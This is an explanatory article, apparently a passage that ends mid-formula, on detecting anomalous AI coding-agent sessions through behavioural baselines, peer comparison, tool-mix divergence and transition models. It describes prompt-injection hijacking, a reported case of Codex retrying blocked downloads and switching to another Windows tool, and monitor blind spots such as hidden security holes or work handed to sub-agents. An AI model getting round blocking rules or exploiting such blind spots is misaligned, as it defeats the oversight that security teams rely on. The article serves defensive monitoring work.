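# Behavioural baselines for AI agents: detecting anomalous sessions by comparison with an agent's own history and with its peers

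## What is a behavioural baseline for an AI agent?

A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of how an AI agent normally works: which tools it uses and how often, how long it runs, which files it opens and which outside servers it contacts. Software can score each new run by how far it departs from the baseline, so that people can focus on the runs that depart most. Banks have monitored card accounts this way for decades, and security teams do the same with employees' logins.

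An attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. A software update can break the agent, and the agent can also pursue a legitimate goal by means that nobody approved. Behavioural baselines are worth trying because some of these problems, though by no means all, change what the agent does in ways that a count of its actions would show, even if nobody had anticipated them.

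Coding agents are a good place to start because they take many actions and leave full records. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model connected to tools for reading and changing files, running commands and using the network. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, enforces permissions and controls how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input.

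### One ordinary session

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a test for invoice dates that fails on machines set to British time. The harness passes this request to the model along with the system prompt and the list of tools. The model requests a search of the code for the test's name, and the harness runs the search and returns the result. The model then calls tools to read two files, edit one of them and run the tests. One test still fails, so the model edits the file again and reruns the tests. They all pass, so it writes the developer a three-sentence summary and stops.

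All of that, from the first prompt to the last action, is one session. It took seven tool calls (a search, two reads, two edits, two test runs) and perhaps four minutes. The session's trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls, results and timings.

This trace is unremarkable on its own, but a few hundred like it describe how this particular agent usually behaves. It reads before it edits, runs the tests after nearly every change, rarely contacts an outside server, and has never opened the operating system's password store. If it opens that store tomorrow, the session will stand out. The description applies to one agent instance, meaning one deployed agent with its own identity, such as the copy tied to this developer or this repository. Another instance of the same product, running an automated job every night, could normally behave very differently.

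### Describing the normal or describing the bad

A baseline is a description of normal behaviour. Anomaly detection software uses it to flag behaviour that departs from the normal. Rule-based detection software relies instead on descriptions that analysts write after studying past attacks, and it flags anything that matches them.

*Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) reviews the trade-off between rules and anomaly detection across card fraud, money laundering, telephone fraud and computer intrusion. Methods built from known cases can only catch kinds of wrongdoing that somebody has already seen, and criminals change their habits once a detection method becomes known. However, the review quotes a 1994 observation that a small number of known attacks caused most computer break-ins, so automating the search for those attacks would catch a good deal. Rules also let an analyst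 see at once which suspicious act triggered an alert, while an anomaly detector may only report that a session was strange.

For AI agents the catalogue of past misconduct is still short, which strengthens the case for describing the normal. It doesn't make rules redundant.

### From user profiles to peer groups

Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* described how to detect intrusions by profiling normal use. It rested on the hypothesis that anyone exploiting a computer's weaknesses will use it abnormally. The model kept profiles of "subjects", usually users but sometimes programs acting for them. Each profile described a subject's normal use of files, programs and devices with simple statistics, such as how often an event occurred in a given period or how much of a resource the subject consumed. The system recorded an anomaly when new activity differed too much from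 the profile. Much of this design also applies to AI agents, with an agent instance as the subject instead of a user.

The next distinction comes from fraud research. In a 2001 conference paper, *Unsupervised Profiling Methods for Fraud Detection*, Bolton and Hand described two ways to find suspicious accounts without labelled examples of fraud. One compares an account's recent activity with its own past. The other compares the account with others that used to behave like it.

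Their later review illustrates the first with customers who use one card for petrol and another for the supermarket. Buying groceries with the petrol card is unusual for such a customer, but no general rule about bad purchases would catch it, because groceries are among the least suspicious purchases.

Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007) tested the second method more fully on credit card data in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*. For each account, they picked out a group of accounts with similar behaviour. They assumed that the group would keep behaving like the account over time, and flagged the account when its behaviour became very different from the group's. They contrasted this with the traditional approach of building a profile for each account.

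Security vendors later sold both ideas under the name of user and entity behaviour analytics, or UEBA. An "entity" here is something other than a person, such as a device, server or application. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes a current product that compares a user's actions with the user's own history, the behaviour of peers and the organisation as a whole. In principle, an AI agent is another entity to which the same comparisons can be applied.

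### Why rules for human intruders misfire on agents

There is some evidence that existing detection rules struggle to tell a working agent from an intruder, which strengthens the case for agent baselines. *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), by the security company Sophos, examines seven days of data from June 2026, collected by the company's protection software on customers' Windows machines. The analysts identified which detection rules AI coding agents had triggered and sorted the hits using ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques by purpose. They calculated shares by counting distinct machines, so that one agent triggering the same rule a thousand times would not distort the figures.

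| Type of rule | Largest categories of hits |
|---|---|
| Blocking (stops the action) | Credential access 56.2%, execution 28.8% |
| Silent (records the action only) | Evasion 38.5%, command and control 34.0%, execution 11.1% |

Credential access means obtaining passwords and other login data. Execution means running code. Evasion means avoiding detection, and command and control is the network traffic an intruder uses to direct a compromised machine.

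In one case, Codex tried to download the Python installer with certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates that attackers often use to fetch files. A rule blocked it. One second later the agent tried again with a different destination for the file, and about ten minutes after that it ran through several more variations. It then switched to bitsadmin, another built-in Windows tool, and a different rule blocked that too. The file was the ordinary installer from Python's own website, but human intruders also try one method after another, and Sophos remarks that this kind of switching used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script.

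The rule with the most credential-access hits detects programs that decrypt login data stored by a web browser. In the example shown, GStack, a popular add-on pack for coding agents, triggered it by decrypting browser data to automate a browser. The analysts judged this almost certainly benign but still thought blocking it was right. They were less sure about a case in which a rule stopped the coding agent Cursor from writing a script to the Windows startup folder, where it would have run at every login. The file's name suggested a harmless application, but the analysts did not have its contents.

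Some of the alerts in this dataset look like plain mistakes, others caught an agent doing something risky for an innocent reason, and a few remain unexplained. Nobody sorted them all into harmless and harmful, so the data are not enough to calculate an error rate for the rules.

The sample also covers only one week, one operating system and one vendor's customers. Sophos' *AI Security 2026 Report* (2026) puts that customer base at over 625,000 organisations, but the analysis does not give the number of machines that ran agents or the number that set off a rule. Readers can't work out the totals from the percentages, because counts of 41, 21 and 3 out of 73 would produce the published shares for the three largest blocking categories, and so would counts in the thousands. Sophos calls the analysis a first pass and says the shift is "not large yet". The examples are solid evidence that ordinary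 agent work can look like an attack, but the week's data does not show how often it does.

If a developer's agent uses the GStack browser tool every day, decrypting browser data is part of its normal pattern, so a baseline would spare the developer a daily false alarm. But a thief who hijacked the agent and took the same route to the same data would also look normal. The analysts recommend adjusting some rules for known agent behaviour and keeping others in force no matter who triggers them. That seems right, and it means using baselines alongside rules.

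### What each comparison can reveal

A self-history baseline, built only from one agent instance's earlier sessions, can reveal changes in that instance's behaviour. It suits an agent that worked normally until it was hijacked. It cannot expose an agent that was configured badly from the first day, because the bad behaviour is already in the history, and a new instance has no history to compare against. Many changes are also innocent. If a developer switches the agent from fixing small bugs to rebuilding a database, nearly everything measurable about its sessions will change.

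Comparing an agent with a cohort, a set of agent instances similar enough to compare (UEBA products call it a peer group), can expose an agent that was wrong from the start, provided the others were not wrong in the same way. It also copes better than self-history with changes that all the agents share. Suppose a company updates the model behind all its coding agents overnight and every one of them starts running twice as many searches. Each agent would depart sharply from its own history but still resemble the others. For the same reason, cohort comparison can miss a bad change that the agents share, such as a faulty update that reaches the whole cohort at once. An agent with a rare but legitimate job may also look odd among its peers for as long as it runs.

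Both comparisons miss some harm. In the invoice-date example, an agent could fix the test and introduce a security hole in the same edit. The trace would still show seven tool calls in four minutes, and the tests would pass. A baseline built from tool counts and timings cannot detect this, so a person or another program has to read the code.

The reverse error, treating a session as a problem because it is unusual when nothing is wrong with it, is more common. In fraud detection, Bolton and Hand made it a basic principle that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish that a fraud took place. They proposed treating its output as a suspicion score, which investigators can use to decide where to look first. Microsoft likewise says that an anomaly in UEBA does not necessarily indicate malicious or even suspicious behaviour. The equivalent for an agent session is its deviation score, which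 measures only the session's distance from the baseline.

Judging a detector therefore takes more than counting the strange sessions it finds. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful or faulty. Prevalence is the share of all sessions that are harmful or faulty. People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision, but the two can differ enormously. In Bolton and Hand's example, a system correctly classifies 99% of honest records and 99% of fraudulent ones, but because only 1 record in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about 9% of its flags are right.

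### How many organisations have baselines for agents

Security teams are divided over whether they can establish a behavioural baseline for AI agents. In November 2026 the security company Abnormal AI published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to Abnormal AI, 46% said they were "not at all effective" at establishing what normal agent behaviour looks like. The trade outlet IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining it, but Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective.

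That leaves few people in the middle, which is strange for a skill this new. The respondents graded their own organisations, and nobody tested whether the confident ones had baselines that worked. Other answers also seem inconsistent. Some 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities (the accounts that software uses) than from people. Yet 76.2% kept baselines for user sign-ins, while only about half kept them for AI agents and about half for service accounts.

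The survey's sponsor, Abnormal AI, also has an interest in the results because it sells a behavioural security platform, including tools to control a company's AI and protect it against "rogue AI". The survey found that 43% of respondents expect AI agents to receive their largest investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years. The figures are best read as a rough sign of how security staff feel about the problem.

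The obstacles to behavioural baselines in general that respondents cited most often were false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity. With agents, it can be hard even to tell which agent acted, which a team needs to know before it can define what is normal for that agent. A security chief at a software company described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. Help Net Security explains that in such a case, a team may see the network traffic but still struggle to trace it to an agent.

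## What counts as one agent, and what can be recorded?

A security team has to decide which past sessions belong to an agent before it can compare that agent with its own history. One developer may run two coding agents on several repositories, and each agent may start helper agents. The team could group these sessions by person, product, repository or job, and each grouping gives a different history.

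### Whose history?

The developer is the obvious unit because companies already keep accounts and logs by person, but one developer's history can mix agents that work very differently. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about eight months of sessions from 43 developers, of whom 37 used Claude Code and 22 used Codex, so at least 16 used both. Claude Code's three most common tools are Bash, Read and Edit, while Codex's are exec_command, write_stdin and apply_patch. If the baseline counts tools by name, a developer who switches products will seem to have changed completely, even if the work is the same.

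Grouping sessions by repository keeps the programming language, test commands and directories fairly steady, but it mixes the sessions of everyone who works there. It can also leave very few sessions to compare. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agents from 40,565 public repositories, an average of about 16 sessions per repository over nearly 17 months.

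An automated job, such as a nightly update of software libraries, should have the most regular history, because it gets much the same instructions every time and nobody interrupts it. None of these datasets tests this, however.

The most useful unit is probably one product working for one developer or job on one repository, but narrower units contain fewer sessions. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week of GitHub Copilot use in June 2026 and found that the median user had two sessions. At that rate, collecting fifty sessions takes almost six months, though the data are a sample and the true rate may be higher. Until then, a team can also use the history of similar agents.

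A team can regroup the same sessions under a different unit later if it stores an identifier for each unit. The Copilot records, for example, carry separate anonymised identifiers for the user, the machine, the copy of the code editor and the session.

### Sub-agents

A sub-agent is a helper that the main agent starts to handle part of a task. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent delegated at least one task to a sub-agent in 48% of Claude Code sessions.

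Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, shows how far they can dominate the records. The study covers 857 Claude Code sessions from a single heavy user. Only 59 were conversations with that user, and 567 were sub-agent sessions. Another 154 were continuations that began after the software had summarised an overlong conversation, and 21 were short sessions that generated suggested prompts. (These add up to 801, which is the number Mason counts as active.)

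Main sessions and sub-agents need separate baselines. In a pooled baseline for this user, the typical session would be a sub-agent's, and an ordinary conversation would look abnormal. Mason also measured how many times, on average, the model reprocessed each byte of tool output before the session ended, a figure that grows with session length. The median was 84.4 for main sessions and 12.8 for sub-agents.

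The team also needs a combined total for the main agent and its sub-agents, because a hijacked main agent could hand the harmful step to a sub-agent. Claude Code can supply this total because, according to Anthropic, its traces place a sub-agent's model requests and tool calls under the parent's tool call. This feature is still in beta, and the names in the records may change between releases.

### Borrowed accounts and short lives

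When an agent logs in with a developer's credentials, the server logs the agent's actions as the developer's. A baseline for that account then combines the developer's behaviour with the agent's. Help Net Security points out that an agent may use a system that the person who assigned the task never uses directly. That use would look odd in the person's history even if the task required it.

An agent's finished work does not reliably show which agent did it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that Codex submits its changes as pull requests (proposals to merge code), while Claude Code tends to leave a co-author line on each saved change. PRArena, which tracks agents' pull requests, therefore had no data on Claude Code, although the same paper found it to be the most widely adopted agent. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that users can switch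 off all such marks in configuration files. Giving each agent its own account or access token would be more reliable, because the server's log would then distinguish the agent from the person.

Agents that run for only seconds, like the one on the virtual machine in the security chief's example, have no history to compare against if a team builds baselines by machine. Each session in AgentLogs, for example, runs in a fresh sandbox, a temporary isolated environment, so every session would be the first on its machine. Help Net Security notes that attribution is especially hard when an agent exists for a single job or runs several layers deep inside another process. Whatever launches the agent therefore has to tag its records with the identity of something that lasts, such as the job or the parent session, and send them elsewhere before the machine disappears.

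Even with perfect attribution, a very short session contains little evidence. If an agent makes three tool calls and one contacts an outside server, its share of network calls is 33%, but that figure means almost nothing with so few calls.

### Where the records come from

Claude Code and Codex both save a log of every session by default. According to Zhu and colleagues, the logs contain the model used, the permission mode, the user's messages, tool calls with their full arguments, the results, timestamps and token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The logs also include the model's reasoning, but it is encrypted. The files are stored on the machine where the agent works, so an agent that can run commands there may be able to alter them.

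A second route is OpenTelemetry, an open standard that programs use to report their activity to a separate collector. Anthropic describes three kinds of data that Claude Code can export this way. Metrics are running totals, such as tokens, cost and decisions about tool use. Log events record each prompt, model request, error and tool result. Traces show how model requests and tool calls nest inside each interaction. Metrics are enough for a crude baseline, but anything that depends on the order of actions needs events or traces.

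A third route is hooks, which are small programs that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as just before a tool call. Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* describes an open-source tool from Asymptote Labs that combines hooks with OpenTelemetry. Beacon sets up Claude Code and Codex to export OpenTelemetry data to a collector on the same machine. For Cursor, it installs hooks that report prompts, commands, approval decisions and file edits. It converts all of this data into one format, which a company can forward to its security systems.

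Beacon does not monitor operating system processes or offer general tracking of credential use. If an agent runs a script that contacts an unknown server, Beacon would probably record the command that started the script but miss the connection. A team worried about stolen data would also need network logs.

### What to measure, and what can distort it

The table lists the main families of features. The last column lists changes to the software or its settings that could change a feature's value even though the agent's behaviour stays the same.

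| Feature | Where it comes from | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and order | Session log, events or traces | Renamed, merged or split tools |
| Command types | Text of the shell commands | New wrapper scripts, new sorting rules |
| Files and directories | Arguments of file tools and shell commands | A switch from the file tool to shell commands |
| Network destinations | Arguments of web tools, network logs | A new company proxy that hides the final address |
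| Permission requests and refusals | Tool-decision records, hooks | A switch to automatic approval |
| Retries | Failed calls followed by similar ones | Retries inside the client that never reach the log |
| Tokens | Usage figures for each model request | Different treatment of reused input |
| Timing | Timestamps | Waits for a person, commands moved to the background |
| Sub-agents started | Traces, calls to the delegation tool | Separate log files for sub-agents |

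The distortion can be large for token counts. Most of a model's input at each step is earlier conversation, which the provider stores and reuses. Claude Code's main input field excludes this reused part, while Codex's total includes it. In TraceLab, the median step reused about 126,000 tokens in Claude Code and 116,000 in Codex, and added fewer than 900 new ones in either. Comparing the two fields directly would make Codex appear to read over a hundred times as much. Zhu and colleagues therefore had to convert both to a common definition before comparing them.

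Tool counts also depend on the client. Codex can leave a slow command running in the background and use write_stdin to wait for it, so one long command may appear as several calls. About a quarter of the Codex calls with usable timings were to write_stdin. This may partly explain why Codex sessions in TraceLab averaged 183 tool calls and Claude Code sessions 53, although the users and tasks also differed.

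Shell commands are harder to classify than named tools. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) tested classification rules on 500 actions, using labels on which at least five of six leading language models agreed. The rules matched those labels 82.4% of the time for the main type of operation and did worse on the role of the file. Features based on file paths are therefore less reliable than plain tool counts.

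Network use is worth recording because it is rare. In SWE-chat, shell commands such as curl and ssh account for 1.6% of about two million tool calls, and web tools for another 0.3%. A new destination should therefore stand out far more than a few extra file reads. Retries, by contrast, are common. Liu and colleagues found that 9.1% of Copilot turns (a turn is one user prompt and everything the agent does in response) fell into a group marked by failures and repeated attempts, with a median of 36 model calls per turn. So a run of failures like the blocked downloads in Sophos' data is weak evidence until somebody checks what failed and what the agent tried next.

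Some errors come from the labels in the log. Harnesses often send automatic reminders to the model as "user" messages. *TraceDance* (2026) found that people wrote 74.8% of the messages labelled "user" in Claude Code and 30.8% in another agent, OpenClaw. *IdeaTrail* (2026), a dataset of agents that develop research ideas, contains 723 runs in which different tool calls share an identifier. A program that assumes identifiers are unique could attach a result to the wrong call and distort the statistics for each tool.

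In the most extreme case, between 24 November and 8 December 2025, 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions in AgentLogs were requests for code review, a type that is rare at any other time. Richards and colleagues think GitHub briefly recorded these requests as agent sessions. If so, a baseline built from that fortnight would mostly reflect a temporary change in logging.

Recording the model and software version with every session makes such changes easier to trace, but logs don't always include them. The model is missing from 25.3% of AgentLogs sessions, and a 2025 version of Anthropic's telemetry documentation lists the Claude Code version as off by default in metrics.

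### What real sessions look like

| Dataset | Sessions | Drawn from | Median tool calls | Mean tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceLab, by Zhu and colleagues | 4,265 | 43 developers | 25 | 101.4 |
| Copilot data, by Liu and colleagues | 13.5 million | 3.2 million users | 13 | 43.6 |
| SWE-chat, by Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 | 589 users | – | About 111 |
| AgentLogs, by Richards and colleagues | 635,886 | 40,565 repositories | – | 45.6 |

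In TraceLab, a quarter of sessions had 8 tool calls or fewer and half had 25 or fewer. One in ten had at least 176, and one in a hundred had at least 1,438. These few very large sessions raise the mean to four times the median. Duration is even more skewed. The median Copilot session lasted 4.2 minutes and the mean was 62.6 minutes.

The rows are not directly comparable, because "session" has two meanings. In AgentLogs it is one run on one request, like the repair of the invoice-date test. In the other three it is a whole conversation, which may contain many requests. TraceLab averages 10.8 tool calls per request, so the cloud agents in AgentLogs made about four times as many calls per request, although the table seems to show the reverse. A team needs to use one meaning consistently.

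None of these samples represents coding agents in general. The TraceLab researchers recorded their own group's work. SWE-chat covers developers who chose to publish their logs, and it probably misses many sessions whose output the developer abandoned. About 16% of its sessions come from the logging company's own repository. AgentLogs includes failures but consists almost entirely of sessions from one product, Copilot's cloud agent. The general shape of the distribution is still convincing, because the mean far exceeds the median both in a small research group and among millions of Copilot users.

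When data are this lopsided, the mean is a poor description of normal. If an agent has 49 sessions of 25 tool calls and one of 1,438, the mean is about 53, which is unlike any of the sessions, while the median is still 25. Taking logarithms also helps because equal ratios become equal distances, so going from 10 calls to 20 counts the same as going from 500 to 1,000. For counts that can be zero, a common choice is log(1 + *n*), where *n* is the count.

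### Are developers consistent?

A personal baseline is most useful if developers differ from one another but each is fairly consistent. One measure of this is the share of variation that lies between developers, *b*/(*b* + *w*). For the logarithm of tool calls per session, for example, *b* is the variance between developers' averages and *w* is the variance of sessions around their own developer's average.

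None of the four datasets has a published figure for this share. It would have to be large for a personal baseline to be much narrower than the group's. If it were 30%, the spread of one developer's sessions would be √0.7, or 84%, of the whole group's, so the personal baseline would be only 16% narrower. The TraceLab release keeps a stable pseudonym for each user, so anyone could calculate the share for that group.

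Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort sessions by the user's manner, such as precise and demanding or vague. On average, a user's most common type matched 74.5% of their sessions. This suggests that users prompt somewhat consistently, but it is little evidence of how agents act. The model's labels also matched human labels in only 69 of 100 test sessions. The 74.5% average is too high if it includes the 22% of users who contributed only one session, because a single session always matches its user's most common type.

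Liu and colleagues divided Copilot users into five types. The median number of tool calls per turn ranged from zero for "chat-only" users to 20 for "deep-loop" users. The types are based on one week of data and a median of two sessions per user, so someone who spent that week on a big rebuild could land in a different group the next week.

### What to leave out

A baseline needs far less data than the logs contain. Full traces can include private messages, proprietary code and passwords. Baumann and colleagues ran one program to remove personal details and another to remove credentials before releasing their traces. Zhu and colleagues dropped the text of messages and tool calls and kept only character counts, token counts and times.

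Dropping all the text removes the tool-call arguments needed to identify command types, directories and network destinations, which are among the features most likely to expose a hijacked agent. One compromise is to sort commands and addresses into categories on the developer's own machine and send only the categories. Beacon records everything by default, but according to Help Net Security it has settings that leave out prompts, command output and code changes, or redact them locally.

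The length of a whole conversation is a good candidate for removal. In TraceLab, waiting for the human took up 92.3% of total session time, so this measure mostly reflects how long the developer spends reading, thinking or away from the keyboard. Counting only the time the model and tools spend working makes a better feature and avoids monitoring the developer. Start times raise a similar privacy problem when a person starts the agent by hand, because they amount to a record of that person's working hours. For a nightly job, they are useful and harmless.

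## How is a session compared with the agent's own past?

Once a team knows which sessions belong to an agent instance and has recorded their features, it can score a new session against that history in four ways. The scores cover quantities (such as the number of tool calls), the mix of tools, the order of the calls, and any servers or directories that are new to the agent.

### An invented agent

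All the figures for this agent are invented. The agent works for one developer on one repository of invoicing software. Its 200 past sessions contain about 8,000 tool calls, and its latest session contains 100. The table divides the calls into five types. The last column is part of a calculation explained below.

| Type of call | Past share | New session | Part of the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
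| Read | 0.40 | 0.25 | 14% |
| Search | 0.20 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Edit | 0.20 | 0.15 | 3% |
| Shell | 0.18 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Network | 0.02 | 0.15 | 46% |

The past shares pool all 8,000 calls, so long sessions count for more than short ones. Averaging each session's own shares would weight the sessions equally. When a few sessions are very long, as in the real datasets, the two methods can give quite different baselines.

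A team also has to decide whether to count failed calls. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* includes malformed and rejected calls in an agent's total but leaves them out when calculating proportions. That is reasonable for studying how agents work, but a security team would want to keep a record of rejected calls because a blocked attempt to reach a strange server is the kind of event it is looking for.

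### Quantities

The ordinary z-score is a value's distance from the mean, divided by the standard deviation. It works badly when the history contains extreme values. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, illustrate this with five measurements of one length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If somebody records the fourth as 63.1, the mean rises to 17.65 and the standard deviation to 25.41. The wrong value then has a z-score of only 1.79, below the common cutoff of 2.5, so it goes undetected, an effect statisticians call masking.

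A robust z-score uses medians instead:

*z* = (*x* − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the past values' distances from their own median. With this formula the wrong measurement scores 1,277.5. The median and the MAD become meaningless only when about half of the history is bad. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the data follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Data of another shape need a different constant, as *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) explains. This is another reason to take logarithms of skewed counts first.

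The invented agent's median session has 25 calls, and half of its sessions are within a factor of two of that. Measured in doublings (logarithms to base 2), the MAD is therefore 1. A session of 100 calls is two doublings above the median, so its score is 2/1.4826, or 1.35. If the logarithms are normally distributed, about one session in eleven is at least this long. Without the logarithms, the same history would give a score of about 3.3, and someone would investigate a fairly ordinary long session unnecessarily.

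The formula fails for rare events, which need a different kind of score. If most past sessions made no network calls, the median and the MAD are both zero, so the formula divides by zero.

### The tool mix

Let *P* be the past shares, *Q* the new session's shares and *M* the average of the two, type by type. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions, is

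½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 bit when the two have no tool in common. The older Kullback-Leibler divergence compares *P* with *Q* directly. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* that the Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite if the first distribution contains anything the second lacks. For a coding agent, that could happen whenever somebody installed a new tool.

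The invented session has a divergence of about 0.088 bits. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) offers a way to interpret such a number. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to draw one tool call from the agent's history or from the new session. An observer who sees only the call starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about where it came from, and seeing the call removes 0.088 bits of that on average. This is weak evidence, but the evidence from a hundred calls can add up to a lot.

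Nearly half of the divergence comes from network calls, although they make up only 15% of the session. Shell commands gained more percentage points, but their share about doubled, while the network share rose more than sevenfold. An analyst should see this breakdown as well as the total.

The result also depends on how finely the team sorts the calls. Merging types can never increase the divergence, which would have been 0.075 if the team had counted shell and network calls as one type. For this agent, "shell" covers both running the tests and deleting a folder, so it would be better to split it. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* uses ten operation types, including separate ones for tests and package builds.

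A tool that is missing from the history adds half its share to the divergence. If it accounts for 4% of the new calls, it adds 0.02 bits. Smoothing keeps one stray call from dominating the score of a very short session. The team can add ten imaginary calls to every session, in the baseline's proportions, and reserve a sliver of the baseline for any tool not seen yet. One network call out of eight then counts as 6.7% instead of 12.5%, while 15 out of 100 still counts as 13.8%. (The figure of 0.088 is without smoothing.)

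The formula gives the history and the session equal weight, even though the history has eighty times as many calls. Weighting them by size would be a mistake, because the weighted divergence approaches zero when one is far longer than the other, however different they are. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) reports worse results when books are weighted by size.

### How much divergence comes from chance

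Even a perfectly normal session will not match the baseline exactly. If its *n* calls were independent draws from a baseline with *K* types, the average divergence would be roughly

(*K* − 1) / (8*n*) nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. With five types and 100 calls, the formula gives 0.007 bits, so the invented session is about twelve times as far from the baseline as expected by chance. With eight calls, it gives 0.09 bits, so an eight-call session could score as high as the invented one by chance alone. The approximation is crude for such short sessions, because the baseline predicts only 0.16 network calls in eight calls. Averaging over every possible eight-call session gives about 0.11 bits.

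Richter and colleagues calculated how many independent draws are enough to tell which of two known distributions produced them. At 0.088 bits, about 50 calls would keep the error rate at or below 5% if the software weighs each call by how much more likely it is under one distribution than the other. If the software instead classifies each call separately and takes a majority vote, their guarantee requires about 770 calls, so counting suspicious calls can discard most of the evidence. Detection is harder in practice because nobody knows in advance what the abnormal distribution looks like.

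Real tool calls are also far from independent. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a test in which agents build whole repositories, found that strong models tend to cycle between editing and running tests, while weaker ones often cycle between listing directories and reading files. An agent in such a loop may make forty shell calls for a single reason. If 100 calls carry as much information as 20 independent ones, the divergence expected from chance rises fivefold, to 0.036 bits. Differences in task between sessions add more variation.

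*AgentMark* (2026) measured how much agents vary when they repeat the same task. At each step, it elicited a probability distribution over the agent's behaviour, and it compared these distributions between independent runs. On ToolBench, a test of tool use, the average divergence was 0.07 at the first step and 0.18 overall. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, it was 0.08 at the first step and 0.46 overall. These figures compare elicited probabilities rather than tool counts, so they can't serve as thresholds for the invented agent. They show that runs of the same task drift apart as they go on, even when nobody has changed anything.

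Thresholds should therefore come from past sessions rather than the formula. The team can score each of the 200 past sessions against a baseline built from the other 199, then see where the new one ranks, preferably among sessions of similar length. If five of the 200 scored 0.088 or more, the new session is in roughly the top 3%, which is unusual but much less extreme than "twelve times chance" suggests. The ranking already allows for loops and varied tasks, because the past sessions had them too. How high a session must rank to trigger an alert depends on how many alerts people have time to check.

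### The order of calls

Two sessions with the same tool mix can differ greatly in risk, depending on the order of the actions. For example, opening a file of passwords and then contacting a server is more worrying than contacting the server first.

A transition model estimates from the agent's history how often each type of call follows each other type. The surprisal of a step is −log₂ of its estimated probability, so a step that happens half the time has a surprisal of 1 bit and one that happens once in a thousand has about 10 bits.

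A step that has never happened would have infinite surprisal, so the counts need smoothing. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits transition models to agent traces to estimate reliability, adds 1 to every count. Suppose the invented agent has followed a read with an edit 960 times out of 3,200, and with a network call 16 times. Adding 1 to the count for each of the five possible next types gives surprisals of 1.7 and 7.6 bits. Suppose also that none of its 160 network calls has been followed directly by a shell command. That step gets 7.4 bits, slightly less than a read followed by a network call, because 160 examples are too few to show that something never happens.

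Averaging over a whole session hides unusual steps. If the agent's sessions normally average 1.8 bits per step, one 7.6-bit step in a 100-step session raises the average by only 0.06. It is better to also record a second figure, such as the highest total over any five consecutive steps.

One step of memory may also be too little. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests this by comparing the one-step model with a two-step model and penalising the larger one for its extra parameters. If the simpler model fails its checks, the paper advises splitting the data before pooling the counts. However, the paper validated the method only on controlled sets of traces and left raw traces from coding benchmarks for later work.

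*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) looks at runs of four actions and flags rare ones as possible signs of an odd workflow. Runs of four capture more of the order than pairs do, but they need more data. Five types of call make 25 possible pairs and 625 possible runs of four, many of which would hardly ever occur in 8,000 calls. *RepoMirage* (2026) instead merges searching and reading into a single "explore" state. With editing and testing, that leaves only nine possible transitions to estimate.

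### New servers and directories

An agent may contact hundreds of servers and open thousands of directories, most of them rarely, so their shares of its activity mean little. Whether the agent has used them before is more useful. To calculate a first-time-seen score, the software keeps a list of every server and directory the agent has used and checks the session for new ones.

An addition matters more when additions of its kind are rare. Suppose the invented agent contacted a new server in 8 of its last 100 sessions but opened a new directory in 60 of them. By the same surprisal formula, a new server scores 3.6 bits and a new directory 0.7. The rates should come from recent sessions, because nearly everything is new in an agent's first sessions.

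If 12 of the 15 network calls in the latest session went to a single server the agent had never contacted, they count as one new server. The team also has to choose what counts as the same place. Almost every page will be new if it records full web addresses, but if it records only the site's name, all of GitHub becomes one familiar destination, including a repository that an attacker controls. Similarly, a new folder inside the project should count for much less than a first visit to the folder that holds the developer's login keys.

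### Combining the scores

The 12 calls to the unknown server affect three of the scores, because they raise the network share, create unusual steps and add a new destination. Suppose the session ranks in the top 3% for tool mix, the top 4% for order and the top 8% for new servers. Multiplying these percentages gives a probability of about one in 10,000, but that would be right only if the scores were independent, and here all three mostly reflect the same 12 calls.

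The quantities overlap too, since a session with more calls usually uses more tokens and takes longer. The standard correction is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how features vary together. For two z-scores *a* and *b* with correlation *r*, its square is

(*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*) / (1 − *r*²)

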